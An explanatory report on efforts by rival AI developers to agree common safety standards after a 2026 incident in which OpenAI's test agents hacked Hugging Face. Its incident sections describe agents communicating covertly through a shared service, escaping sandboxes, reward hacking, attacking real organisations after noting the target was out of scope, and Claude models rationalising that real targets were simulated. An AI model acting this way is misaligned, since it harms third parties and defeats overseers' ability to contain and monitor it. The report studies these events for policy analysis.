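# Industry-wide AI safety standards after a competitor's incident: how rival developers have tried to agree common norms, and why the agreements are fragile

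## What is a shared safety standard for AI developers?

A shared safety standard is a rule on safety practice that several competing companies agree to follow, and that is specific enough for someone to check whether they did. In artificial intelligence, these companies are the frontier developers, which train models that are among the most capable of the day. They compete directly, and each has mostly written its own safety rules. Proposals for common rules have come up since 2023. They became much more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and code for other developers.

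### Who the developers are and what they compete for

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly summary from a London law firm, counts four leading laboratories as of late 2026: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Elon Musk's xAI, which some later documents list under SpaceX. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks from their own models: these four plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Nvidia. No Chinese developer is on that list, though 17 Chinese companies made their own pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024.

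These companies compete for customers, researchers, computing power and funding. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, the largest such sale in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The companies also compete for the technical lead. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The first company to do this might pull away from the others. The statement also says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Most safety measures take time or money, so when these companies make promises to each other about safety, they are usually also agreeing to limits on how they compete.

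### From a company's own policy to a law

People use "policy", "commitment" and "standard" loosely in this field, and the differences decide what anyone can expect of a company.

A company's own policy binds nobody else, and the company can change it when it likes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets out the dangers Anthropic tests for and how it responds to them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how such documents change, found nine public versions of Anthropic's policy.

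A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety practice that no law requires a company to make. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety policies like the one Anthropic already had. Companies can make the same promise and still agree on little, since each Seoul signatory chose for itself which dangers to cover and where to set its limits.

A shared standard goes further because it sets the same rule for every member. One of the few clear examples comes from the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that all six had agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by 31 December 2026. The duty and the date are the same for everyone, and a journalist could ask each company on 1 January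 for its auditor's name. The Paris Call, a declaration that governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, is less specific. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so two companies could do quite different things and both claim to have kept the promise.

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run or industry-funded body that sets rules for its members and may inspect or punish them. American stockbrokers have the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA. OpenAI disclosed that it was working on something similar with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives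 the planned name and identifies FINRA as the model. FINRA answers to a federal agency, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up their body without government oversight.

A law applies whether or not the company agrees. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety policy. If they materially change the policy, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The European Union combines a law, the AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice that helps companies meet the Act's requirements. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025.

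### What developers try to agree on

Most proposals concern one or more of four things: testing, disclosure, incident reporting and pace.

Testing before release means checking a model for dangerous abilities before customers get it. Developers mostly check whether it could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, whether it could carry out serious cyberattacks, and how far it can act on its own. They measure its performance on relevant tasks and deliberately try to make it misbehave, which is called red-teaming. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Testing just before release may also be too late, because a model can do damage inside the company first. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies assess risks before each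 new training run and before internal use as well, according to UA.News.

Third-party evaluation gives some of this work to an organization outside the company that built the model, such as a government institute or a non-profit research group. These evaluators usually get access to a particular model for a limited time. An embedded evaluator is an outsider with lasting access similar to an employee's. The difference matters a good deal for shared standards because testing a finished model can show what it is capable of, but an evaluator working inside the company can also see whether staff follow the company's rules.

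Disclosure covers what a company tells the public about its models and tests. Companies usually publish this in a "system card", a document released with a new model that describes its training, limits and test results. Companies choose what to include, which makes comparison difficult. The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standardised format and to create a public repository for them.

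Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that a qualifying safety or security failure has happened. Information sharing means that companies tell each other, usually in confidence, about threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities. An industry can do a lot of one and little of the other. The Frontier Model Forum, a safety group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced an information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025, according to its *Publications*. Such an agreement helps one company fix a weakness that another has found, but it does not by itself notify a regulator.

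Pacing is deliberately slowing the growth of model capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It is the most contentious of the four because companies must give up some of what they are competing for. A company can delay a stage of development. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would put off pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. A company can also withhold a finished model, as OpenAI did in September. Developers could also agree on a ceiling. Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. A ceiling is harder to write into an agreement than a delay because it needs a measure of capability that all the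 companies accept.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which capabilities it tests for, and what it will do if a model has them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Zhu describes three parts: thresholds, evaluations to determine whether a model has crossed one, and a consequence if it has.

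A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which ordinary precautions are no longer enough. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that could meaningfully help novices create and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so a company picks tasks that stand in for it and decides which results would count as a warning. Some companies set the warning level below the real threshold to leave a margin. If the model reaches the warning level, the company is meant to add protections, such as tighter security around the model, limits on who can use it and monitoring of what they do. The company then reassesses the remaining risk and decides whether to go ahead. Researchers call this kind of conditional promise an "if-then commitment".

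In practice, developers often have to use their judgement to decide whether the "if" condition has been met. In 2025, several developers said they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. The frameworks seldom contain the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation or nuclear power.

The required response differs between companies, even where the vocabulary is the same. OpenAI and Meta both had levels called "High" and "Critical" in their 2025 frameworks. At "High", OpenAI required safeguards and security controls, while Meta would not release the model. At "Critical", OpenAI would halt development until its safeguards met a specified standard, and Meta would stop development. xAI instead set its thresholds as scores on public benchmarks, and Nvidia graded models from one to five and required more senior approval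 as the grade rose. Some of these frameworks have since changed, but a dozen published frameworks do not amount to a shared standard if two developers could find the same ability in their models, follow their own policies faithfully, and respond differently.

A framework can also include a competitor clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard or skip a pause because of what rivals do.

### Three tests for any agreement

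Plenty of documents in this field carry impressive signatures. Three tests help to separate a working agreement from a statement of good intentions.

An outsider can tell whether a member complied only if the rule is clear enough to check and somebody outside the company has access to the facts. Both are often missing. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks, partly because there are no standardised external audits. Changes to the commitments themselves can also be hard to follow. Zhu traced 710 commitments through the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of a revision would have alerted a reader to the change. On a strict reading, 64% of the material changes would have gone unnoticed by someone relying on that account. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention counts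 as enough. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. These first estimates deserve some caution, because a language model did much of the initial coding and no other person coded the documents independently of Zhu. Developers can make such changes visible by publishing a fully marked-up text with each revision, as Anthropic has done since version 2.2 of its policy.

**Does anything happen to a member that does not comply?** A government can fine a company or block a product. An industry body can expel a member, but this is a penalty only if membership is worth having. Bad publicity can also be a penalty if someone notices the breach and customers care. When the Paris Call came out, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* observed that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce it. By the end of November, Amodei thought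 that only a law could secure compliance across the industry.

The developers that matter to a shared safety standard are those whose behaviour could change what its members are willing to do, and a long list of signatories may leave them out. When BetaKit reported on the Paris Call, Google and Meta had not signed it, and neither had the governments of the United States and China. The effect of a developer's absence depends on what the agreement covers. If half the frontier developers report their incidents, the authorities learn something useful about that half. An agreement to slow development is more fragile, because one capable company outside it can keep going, which gives the members a reason to abandon the slowdown.

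### The main agreements, July 2023 to December 2026

The September 2026 endorsements of a slowdown and the plan for a standards body are not formal agreements, but the table includes them because later negotiations built on them.

| Date | Agreement or step | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Voluntary commitments at the White House on safety, security and trust | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
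| 26 July 2023 | Launch of the Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 20 May 2024 | Expansion of the Forum | Amazon and Meta |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit | 16 developers from several countries |
| December 2024 | Pledges through the AI Industry Alliance of China | 17 Chinese companies |
| 28 March 2025 | Information-sharing agreement of the Frontier Model Forum | Forum member companies |
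| 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | More than two dozen companies by December 2025 |
| September 2026 | Public endorsements of a slower pace of development | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI |
| 15 September 2026 | OpenAI's confirmation of joint work on a standards body | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (xAI) |
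| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI safety and security | Nine governments and nine companies, on the list from Government.nl |
| 3 December 2026 | First deadlines under the White House Accord: 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | The six Accord companies, according to CNA |

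## What happened in July 2026, and how did rival developers first respond?

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and OpenAI did not realise what they had done until 20 July. By early September, Anthropic had found breaches of its own, Nvidia had launched a security alliance, more than a thousand AI employees had asked for help slowing the field down, and three state legislators had urged the leading companies to negotiate a pact.

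### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest sequence of dates. In May and June the company began training several research models that it did not plan to release. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. The agents worked inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and for many tasks OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet through the same service.

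An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the shared service as a message board and moving through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. By 4 July the agents' traffic had overwhelmed the service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the message board. Testing then resumed.

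OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. Other staff knew at least part of this. The company had the information it needed but did not get it to the people deciding whether to restart. This is an old kind of organisational failure and has little to do with how clever the agents were.

### The attack of 11–13 July

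The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In each task, a model has to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its released products have, to measure what the models could do without them. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model both took part in the intrusion, and the research model did most of it.

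By 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks had set up a new message board. The best outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The researchers counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. OpenAI had meant to keep all these agents apart, but they divided up and assigned work, and ran experiments that risked failure on their own tasks to get information for the others.

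On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. The attack began the next day, and about 700 agents joined it. According to figures Axios took from OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators do not know why so many ended together. OpenAI did not notice the attack for another week.

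Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers, as early accounts had said. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct flags, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. Some agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task but carried on.

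This is an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the research model had rewarded agents for probing the limits of their environment, and that such probing became more common as training went on. This may well have led to the July behaviour. From 13 to 19 July, agents also gained access to OpenAI's own research infrastructure, where they read 956 stored secrets.

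### Hugging Face disclosed first

Hugging Face made the incident public on 16 July, five days before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. The company did not know whose system it was. It guessed that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its protections bypassed or a downloaded unrestricted model, and both guesses were wrong.

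Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

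A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day. OpenAI went public on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes the discovery, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. This was uncomfortable for OpenAI's competitors because it meant that a leading developer could attack another company and find out partly from the victim.

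### What outsiders were able to check

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages of their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

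OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. It could also remove non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They also admit they worried while drafting that they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They investigated the agents' behaviour, so the account of what staff knew in May and June, and why they let the test continue, comes from OpenAI.

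The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts, used both companies' disclosures and METR's investigation for a brief that it published on 21 September. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel called neglected security basics the immediate lesson. Its graver concern was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better-sealed sandboxes would fix the first problem but not the second. The brief, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length, lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, so almost anyone could find support in it for the cause they favoured.

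### Anthropic searched its own records

Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped running them the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations it managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

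The tests ran in environments that a contractor, Irregular, had built. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued the attack. It got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
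- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet, and then reasoned its way back to believing in the simulation. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then explained why its own case was different. OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown weakness to get out, while Claude had used access that had been left open. Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model's goals and conduct match what its developers intend. The distinction was convenient for a company whose reputation rests on safety, and the behaviour of Opus 4.7 did not fit it well.

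On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so misconfiguration could not explain the model's actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, said that the incidents also reflected two alignment problems: the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them keep going, and they had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

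In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January. It published the case on 9 September, after searching about 481 million transcripts, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Other developers had incidents too. Axios reported in late August that Anthropic and Meta had both said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautioned that two cases in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The case for a pattern was much stronger by the end of August. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent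 root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of further incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

A company could easily miss incidents like these. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and the company had generally been checking only a sample of transcripts after the fact. A developer that has reported no breaches may have had none, or may not have looked very hard. Nobody can compare the companies without knowing how many runs each one searched, and a company that searches thoroughly will tend to look worse than one that does not.

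Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to sealed environments, checks before each test, clear instructions about which systems are off limits, and monitoring that can end a run. These practices are concrete enough to check, but they were Anthropic's conditions for its own partners, and no rival had agreed to them.

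METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings, which is the kind of work METR does.

### Nvidia built a coalition around open models

Nvidia responded to Hugging Face's trouble with the blocked models by launching the Open Secure AI Alliance with 36 other companies, including Microsoft and SpaceX. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them, SAN reported in *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Members can share open models, data and defensive tools, so that defenders have AI they can inspect, modify and run on their own equipment. Nvidia argued in its announcement that this would help critical industries to "avoid single points of failure".

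On this account, the danger lay in depending on a few closed suppliers. Hugging Face's experience partly supports that, because the closed models did fail a company during an emergency. But it is only one episode, and a simpler remedy would be for closed providers to give vetted defenders less restricted access. Hugging Face was already passing its complaint on to them. The alliance also had little to offer on the cause of the attack. Better defensive tools might have helped Hugging Face spot the intruders sooner, but they would not have led OpenAI's staff to stop the evaluation on 27 June.

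The alliance also made a political argument that open models are essential to security and that governments should not treat them as a liability. At the time, the Trump administration was debating whether to bar American companies from using Chinese models, and Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. Nvidia had an obvious commercial stake in open models, because organisations that run their own models need hardware. The three absentees sell access to closed models.

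In its August account of the incident, OpenAI warned that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have abilities comparable to those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If that is right, attackers will be able to download much the same models as defenders. The warning also helped OpenAI, because it presented the company's own failure as a problem for the whole field. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

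### Employees and legislators asked for a slower pace

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter, appeared on 28 July, two days before Anthropic disclosed its breaches. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the signatories wanted the US government to support a mechanism to help "deliberately pace" AI development. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed the letter. On 31 August, the company said that the world would benefit from having a coordinated pacing mechanism as soon as possible, provided that it was lawful, verifiable and effective.

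The signatories saw competition as the problem. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues observed in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that no company can slow its rivals. A joint slowdown would put any one developer at less of a disadvantage than stopping alone, which makes it attractive to a developer's leaders. It also draws attention away from mistakes that a single company could have corrected alone. Anthropic, for example, built a tool that blocks escape attempts as they happen within weeks of its own disclosure, without needing a treaty.

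Anthropic gave some evidence that speed contributed to the summer's failures. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Some of the flawed environments let models collect rewards by cheating. Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments, and in simulations the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The company's ordinary models did not go nearly as far in the same simulations. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to catch contributed to its own incidents. A company under less pressure to ship might have caught more of them, although the April freeze also shows that a developer can choose to stop and make repairs on its own.

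On 4 September, legislators Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois published an open letter calling on the leading developers to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing framework, or MAP, and to have third parties verify it. All three had written AI safety laws, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Wiener wrote California's SB 53, Bores wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, and Didech wrote the Illinois law that was the first in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

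Three lawmakers asked the companies for a voluntary pact because, they said, AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They wanted the pact to cover the gap until legislation caught up, and stressed that it should not replace state, federal or international measures. Their proposal named a process but left the negotiators to decide what the companies would slow down, by how much, and what would happen to one that cheated.

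### Self-interest or expertise

Nearly everyone described the problem in a way that called for something they already offered or wanted. Anthropic at first found a configuration error, which a careful company could fix. Nvidia pointed to a lack of open models, METR to a lack of independent investigations, and employees worn down by a race to the race itself. The UN panel observed in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which also supports the case for an international panel.

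A more generous explanation is that people talk about what they know. Hugging Face knew about the blocked models because its staff had run into them, and Anthropic could describe open internet connections because it had just read the transcripts. Laboratory employees see the pressure to ship firsthand, and legislators know how long a bill takes. None of these observations was false, and an industry that wanted to understand what had gone wrong would need most of them.

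Both explanations predict much the same statements in July, so what companies said once the facts were less convenient for them is better evidence. Anthropic withdrew the more comfortable half of its diagnosis within a month and disclosed a fourth breach that nobody outside the company had reported. Hugging Face had the strongest grounds for complaint against closed models but chose not to complain. Those two cases favour the more generous explanation. Nvidia's response can't be tested in the same way, because nothing that emerged over the summer gave it a reason to change its mind.

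The definitions mattered because each called for different members. Nvidia's alliance could share defensive tools without the leading closed laboratories. A pacing agreement would need those laboratories, but would have no obvious need for most of Nvidia's partners. The three developers missing from the alliance were also the three behind the planned standards body.

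## Why does one company's failure make its rivals want a common standard?

After a serious accident at one company, its rivals often propose rules that they would have to follow too, even though they can benefit when some of its customers look for another supplier. Four motives could explain this. They may want to protect a reputation they share with the company that failed. They may want to prevent a strict law or help write it. They may already want a costly safeguard and prefer that their competitors pay for it as well. Or they may expect the rule to hurt a competitor more than it hurts them. One company can have all four motives at once.

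### A reputation held in common

The theory of shared reputation treats an industry's reputation as a commons, meaning a resource, such as a fishery, that many people use and can spoil for each other. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King's 2008 study of the American chemical industry, builds on their earlier work with Michael Lenox, which described this "reputation commons". Outsiders usually cannot see how carefully each company runs its plants, so when one plant leaks, they think worse of every company, and the careless one bears only part of the damage.

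Penalties can spread in the same way. The US government could not work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Insurers then became wary of any business connected with chemicals, including ones that posed no danger to the public. A Dow Chemical vice president recalled that companies learned from Bhopal that even the best safety record would not protect them from someone else's accident.

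The theory should apply well to frontier AI developers, since outsiders can see little of what happens inside them. Anthropic itself did not know about its models' break-ins until it searched its records.

### Share prices after an accident

Economists measure this kind of damage with event studies. They estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved with the market, and subtract that from how the shares actually moved after the accident. The result is the abnormal return, R − (α + βM), where R is the return on the share, M is the return on the market, β is how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is the share's usual drift. Economists add up the abnormal returns over several days to gauge how much harm investors expect.

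Barnett and King applied the method to 735 firms with chemical operations and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. Before Bhopal, an average accident took about 0.3% off the share price of other firms in the same line of business. Between Bhopal and 1989, when the industry set up Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme, the loss was about 1.1%. After that it was negligible. The company that had the accident lost about 1.4% on average over the whole period, so for a few years its rivals lost almost as much. The 0.3% figure is uncertain, though, because only 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal.

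Other studies look at a single disaster. *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) separates firms that used isocyanates, the family of chemicals that leaked at Bhopal, from firms that did not. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) studies electric utilities after the reactor failure in Pennsylvania in March 1979. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) summarises that study's results and adds its own for American utilities after Chernobyl. *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment* (Patten and Nance) examines oil companies after the Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in 1989.

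| Accident | Firms studied | Abnormal return | Period | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 83 utilities | −4.0% | Five weeks | Bowen and colleagues |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Utilities with at least 20% nuclear capacity | −6.6% | Five weeks | Bowen and colleagues |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Utilities with reactors from the same builder | −6.9% | Five weeks | Bowen and colleagues |
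| Bhopal, 1984 | Chemical firms using isocyanates | −1.9% | Five trading days | Kalra and colleagues |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Other chemical firms | −1.2% | Five trading days | Kalra and colleagues |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 99 American utilities | −2.1% | Three days | Aktar |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The 37 with no nuclear capacity | −0.2%, not statistically significant | Three days | Aktar |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 25 oil companies other than Exxon | Positive overall | 15 trading days | Patten and Nance |

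After the Bhopal disaster, Union Carbide's shares fell about 26% in five days, while its rivals' shares fell 1% or 2%. The rivals' losses were only marginally significant, and their shares recovered within 20 trading days. Such a small effect is a little awkward for the theory, because the disaster supposedly ruined the whole industry's reputation. But Barnett and King were measuring how investors reacted to later, smaller accidents, and Bhopal may have made investors more nervous about those. The larger losses after Three Mile Island should also be treated with some caution, because *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* warns that the method used to estimate them can mislead.

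Across the nuclear studies, investors punished companies more if they resembled the one that had failed. This suggests that a rival's accident threatens an AI developer most when outsiders think the developer's own systems could fail in the same way.

Nobody can run this test on Anthropic for July 2026, because it did not list its shares until November. The evidence on how the public judged the developers is thinner and mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had largely avoided the rebukes and that most public criticism was aimed at OpenAI. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, accused them both of gambling with people's lives when he resigned from Anthropic that month.

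Even where the losses are real, we cannot tell from them what managers were thinking. Barnett and King are agnostic about whether such small effects drove chemical companies to regulate themselves, though they believe fear of a larger accident played some part.

### Heading off a law, or helping to write it

Some of the apparent damage to rivals' reputations is probably investors' fear of regulation. After Chernobyl, shares fell most, by 5.6%, at utilities already in difficulty with American nuclear regulators. That was more than twice the fall at the utilities with the most nuclear capacity. The number of people living near a company's reactors made no significant difference. Investors seem to have worried more about stricter regulation than about a similar accident in America. Patten and Nance found signs of the same fear in oil shares, which rose overall but rose less for companies that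 had discussed Alaskan operations in their financial reports.

A company that behaves well on its own still cannot easily escape a law that applies to its whole industry. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the whole industry often suffers the consequences of a failure to self-regulate. A common standard lets companies tell legislators that they have dealt with the problem. The threat of legislation has to remain for the standard to work well. In Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King says that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members.

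By September 2026, according to the newsletter AI Central, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements and, on the same day, dropped its opposition to four California bills. California's governor signed two of them the next day. A company that expects a law has good reason to support one early, while it can still influence the details. It is also possible that OpenAI changed its mind about regulation after finding its agents inside another company's servers.

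### Relief from competition

Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a developer $10 million, and the developer values the added safety at $20 million. If it tests alone, it also loses $30 million of business to faster rivals. It would be $20 million worse off, so it does not test. If every developer has to do the same testing, the $30 million loss disappears and the developer is $10 million better off.

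A company will adopt a safeguard alone only if the benefit it sees is greater than the direct cost plus the business it would lose. It will support a common rule if the benefit is greater than the direct cost. When the benefit falls between those two amounts, a sincere company will campaign for a rule it does not yet follow.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were describing this situation from the inside. But it is hard to say how much business a company would lose by slowing down alone, and one that prefers not to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the loss. Anthropic's April freeze showed that a company can afford at least some precautions without a pact.

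### Raising rivals' costs

A company can also support a rule whose safety benefits it does not believe in. If the required testing costs the company $10 million but holds back a competitor enough to bring in $15 million of new business, the rule pays for itself. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

AI Central made roughly this charge in September. It argued that the companies whose engineering practices had caused the crisis were now writing the response, and that the large laboratories could afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than developers of open models could. It also pointed out that neither the Senate's draft bill nor the proposals from OpenAI and Amodei dealt with how to build a sandbox, manage weaknesses in internal systems or run a dangerous evaluation. The newsletter took this as a sign that preventing another escape was not the main aim.

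The gap was real, but it is weak evidence of a motive, since a rule may well burden competitors without that being why a company supports it. Better sandboxes would not have corrected the decision to let OpenAI's test continue after the June alert, but an outside evaluator might have questioned it. Anthropic's conditions for its testing partners were also the kind of engineering measures that AI Central found missing.

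### Telling sincere support from strategic support

Almost any public statement in favour of common rules fits all four motives. Soon after Bhopal, Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." He may have believed it, and many of his competitors came to agree, but it also helped Union Carbide if people believed it. OpenAI's description of its incident as a warning shot for the world is ambiguous in the same way.

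A company's actions before its rivals join are more informative about its motives. If it adopts a costly rule alone, it gives up the protection of a common rule and imposes nothing on anyone else, so a wish to raise rivals' costs is a poor explanation. A company that waits may still be sincere, because it may be unable to afford to go first. Early adoption also means little if the company was already doing what the rule requires. Stronger evidence would be that it kept to the rule after its rivals had declined, or supported a version that hurt its own business most.

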